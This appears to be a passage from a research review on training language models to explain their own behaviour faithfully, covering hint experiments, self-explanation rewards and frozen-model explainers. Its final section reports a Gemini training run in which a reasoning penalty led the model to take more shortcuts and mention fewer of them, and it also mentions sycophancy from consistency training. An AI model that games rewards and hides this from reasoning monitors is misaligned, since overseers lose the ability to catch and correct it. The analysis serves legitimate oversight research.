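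The housing officer might well prefer the second, because a model that judges messages by danger is more useful than one that correctly reports judging them by their greetings. But the model's explanations would then not account for the labels it gave before the training, and their accuracy would not show that the model can observe how it works. To find out whether the explanations or the behaviour changed, researchers have to hold the behaviour fixed or measure how much it changed.

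### Rewarding reasoning that supports predictions

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, turned the simulatability test into a training method. In the main version, a model answers a question that contains a hint, writing out its reasoning first, and also answers the same question without the hint. A second model, the simulator, reads the reasoning and the first answer and predicts the answer given without the hint. The reasoning counts as faithful if the prediction is right, so it must mention the hint's influence when the hint changed the answer and claim no influence when it didn't. The method allows the model to keep following hints.

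When the prediction is wrong, the model gets up to ten attempts to rewrite its reasoning so that it states the influence. Training then makes the successful versions more likely and the failed ones less likely. This method was about five times as efficient as letting the model find faithful reasoning by trial and error.

The questions all had two options. They covered whether one sentence follows from another, moral judgements (two sets) and law, and most sets supplied 1,000 questions for training and 2,000 for testing. Hase and Potts measured success with

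score = √(recall × specificity)

Recall is the share of hint-influenced answers that the simulator labels as influenced, and specificity is the share of uninfluenced answers that it labels as uninfluenced. A simulator that labeled every answer as influenced would have perfect recall but a score of zero.

After training, GPT-OSS-120B's score rose by 31 to 48 percentage points, depending on the question set. On the sentence problems, recall rose from 12% to 87%, and the simulator wrongly flagged fewer than 3% of the uninfluenced answers as influenced. Instructions alone worked less well than training. With the best of four prompts, which described the test to the model, Qwen3-235B still scored 25 points lower than it did with training.

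In one test question, a woman asks whether it was morally unacceptable to eat a donut that her husband was saving for himself, and adds that she thinks the answer is no. Before training, the model answered no and explained that the offence was minor. After training, it wrote that eating the donut was inconsiderate and that it would otherwise answer yes, but would adapt its response to her view. It then answered no. Without her opinion in the prompt, the model does answer yes.

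Hase and Potts checked whether training had changed the model's answers or its reasoning by using a simulator that was given the answer but not the reasoning. This simulator would also have improved if the answers had become easier to predict. Its performance stayed about the same in the hint experiments, so the gain came from the reasoning text. Hase and Potts had also included many of the model's answers to the hint-free questions in the training data to keep those answers stable.

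This is good evidence that the answers did not shift to suit the explanations, but the process behind the answers may still have changed. The untrained model reached "no" without writing anything about the woman's opinion. The trained model writes that it will defer to her and then does so, perhaps partly because it has just written that it will. If so, its reasoning would accurately describe how the trained model reaches the answer, but not reveal how the untrained model reached the same one.

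Training helped much less without hints. When a model instead wrote related questions, for example by swapping "most" for "least", training improved the simulator's accuracy by only about 2 points. On two of the four question sets, the simulator that saw no reasoning also improved, so the answers there had become more predictable. On the other two, the benefit of reading the reasoning grew from 1.5 points to 2.4 on one and 3 on the other.

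The gains from training with hints carried over to kinds of hint not used in training. A smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, also improved by 28 to 47 points on three new question sets. But the gains transferred little to hints against an option, such as a note marking it as incorrect. Qwen3-235B's score rose from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an option, but only from 53% to 57% for hints against one. Hase and Potts also saw no transfer between hints and ordinary related questions. So even if a trained model's explanations acknowledge that it followed a professor's opinion, they will often be less open about a note that ruled an option out.

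### Rewarding a mention only when it is true

Hase and Potts trained the reasoning a model writes before its answer, while Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, trained the explanation it writes after the answer. They inserted a single word or someone's opinion into a question and checked whether the model's answer changed. The model received a reward of 1 if its explanation mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer or left out one that hadn't, and 0 otherwise. Half of the insertions in the data had changed the answer, so a model that always or never mentioned them would earn the reward only half the time.

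The researchers first trained models only to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. Qwen3-8B became fairly good at this for inserted words, with a correlation of about 0.55 between its replies and the truth. But when these models explained their answers, they still rarely mentioned the influences they had learned to detect. The explanations changed only when the researchers added a separate reward for mentioning those influences.

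The table gives the correlation between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. A correlation of 1 is perfect, and 0 means no relationship. The familiar sets are the ones the training questions came from, although the test questions were new.

| Model and insertion | Familiar sets, before | Familiar sets, after | New sets, before | New sets, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
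| Llama 3.1 8B, words | 0.05 | 0.54 | −0.07 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, opinions | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-8B, words | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-8B, opinions | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.69 |

Only one of the four results on new question sets, the 0.69 that Cheah and colleagues emphasise, comes close to the scores on familiar sets. Training on one kind of insertion also did little to improve results on the other. The transfer result they highlight is a correlation of 0.178, and their text and table are inconsistent about which kind of insertion the model had trained on.

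The scoring was also lenient, because software counted any appearance of the inserted word as a mention. In one example, the word "tutorially" turned an answer option into "give directions in an tutorially organized fashion", and Llama stopped choosing it. The trained model's explanation repeated the word while dismissing that option, and this earned the reward even though the explanation didn't acknowledge that the word had made any difference.

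The researchers identified the influential insertions only once, using the model before training, and did not update those labels as training changed the model. They acknowledge that some of the gain may come from the model's answers drifting towards the old labels, but they did not measure this drift.

### Explaining a model that cannot change

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* by freezing the model they wanted to explain. They trained a copy of it to explain the frozen model, and trained other models on the same data for comparison. They got the correct explanations from experiments on the frozen model.

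In one task, the explainer had to predict what would happen if researchers replaced some of the frozen model's activations with activations from another prompt. For example, the model is completing "Paris is the capital of", and the new activations come from the same sentence about Rome. In another task, a multiple-choice question ended with a line such as "Hint: A", and the explainer had to predict the effect of removing it. An explanation counted as correct only if it was right about whether the answer would change and what the new answer would be. With Qwen3-8B as the frozen model, the results were:

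| Explainer | Replaced activations | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Trained copy of Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Trained Llama 3.1 8B | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The original model was frozen, so training must have made the explanations fit its behaviour and not the reverse. None of the other training experiments establishes this as firmly. The drawback is that the trained copy explains the original model rather than itself. Training may have changed how the copy would answer, so a developer who wanted accurate explanations would have to use the original for the task and the copy only to explain the original's answers.

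Li and colleagues interpret the copy's advantage as privileged access, but a third task suggests that an explainer may only need activations similar to those of the model it explains. Explainers described what kinds of text activate a given feature in Llama 3.1 8B, and a judge model scored the descriptions out of 100. The trained copy scored 76.2, the earlier Llama 3 8B scored 77.0, and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. The larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 63.9, but 74.1 when the researchers first trained a component to translate the 8B model's activations into the 70B model's.

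The explainers also received the relevant activations as input in two of the three tasks, so they did not have to retrieve them. In the hint task they saw only text. A copy could have worked out what it would answer without the hint, the kind of self-simulation Binder and colleagues suspected in their models. This would still help to find out whether a hint mattered.

Karvonen and colleagues used Qwen3-8B and a version of Llama 3.1 8B, much the same pair as in the table, and found no advantage for self-knowledge. The choice of models therefore probably doesn't explain the disagreement. They trained their models on claims about behaviour in ordinary conversations, where it may be harder for a model to simulate its own answer than on a multiple-choice question.

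### Optimising for consistency

All three training methods reward some form of agreement between explanations and behaviour. Pres and colleagues want to make such agreement a general goal of training, alongside accuracy and helpfulness. Their proposal covers faithful reasoning, stated confidence that matches how often the model is right, and answers that stay the same when only the user's opinion changes. They expect that training on several kinds of consistency could make a model consistent in ways the training did not cover, but the failed transfer in Hase and Potts's experiments is a reason to doubt this.

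A model can also be consistent without being useful. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that it might give only cautious answers that never contradict one another, so they would combine the consistency score with ordinary rewards for helpfulness. A model that always agrees with the user is also consistent, and they cite experiments in which consistency training made models more sycophantic.

The main limitation for explanations is that rewarding agreement with the model's answers would not correct Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim that it carried the one when adding. The proposal also allows rewards based on changes to a model's activations, as in Li and colleagues' work, and these could penalise a false account of the method. But someone would first have to find out how the model adds.

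Training can also lower the mismatch score by changing either the explanation or the behaviour. Pres and colleagues conjecture that training either one will improve the other, because better-behaved models are easier to explain and models that explain themselves well are easier to control. A developer who wants explanations that reveal faults needs to keep the behaviour fixed until someone has read the explanations.

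### When training penalises what the model writes

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) reports that Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning during training. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task properly, for instance by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't work otherwise. Over the course of training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but the share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

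Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives further details. Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, so the model was probably taking more shortcuts while writing less about them. In a comparable run where the penalty could not depend on the reasoning, the model kept discussing shortcuts about as often as before. The penalty therefore probably caused the drop in discussion, although the evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any production model.

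The penalty depended on what the model wrote, so here too the model could satisfy the training in two ways, by taking fewer shortcuts or by not mentioning them. Hase and Potts's reward depended on both the text and the answer to a second question, so the model lost part of its reward if it left out an influence.

OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* reports that including a monitor of the reasoning in the reward produced more capable and better-behaved agents when the optimisation was light. It also found that a monitor that reads the reasoning can be far better at catching reward hacking than one that sees only actions and outputs. A developer who trains against such a monitor risks losing that advantage. Google cites its accident as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

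Training can make a model's reasoning look clean more often while making clean-looking reasoning weaker evidence that the model took no shortcut, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that before training a model takes shortcuts on 20 of every 100 tasks, and mentions shortcuts only when it takes them. If it leaves 11.2% of its shortcuts unmentioned, its reasoning looks clean on about 82 tasks, and about 2 of those (2.7%) involve a shortcut. Now suppose that training raises the number of shortcuts by 26%, to about 25, and the unmentioned share to 36.4%. The reasoning then looks clean on about 84 tasks, but about 9 of those (11%) involve a shortcut, so a reader who trusts clean-looking reasoning is about four times as likely to be wrong as before.
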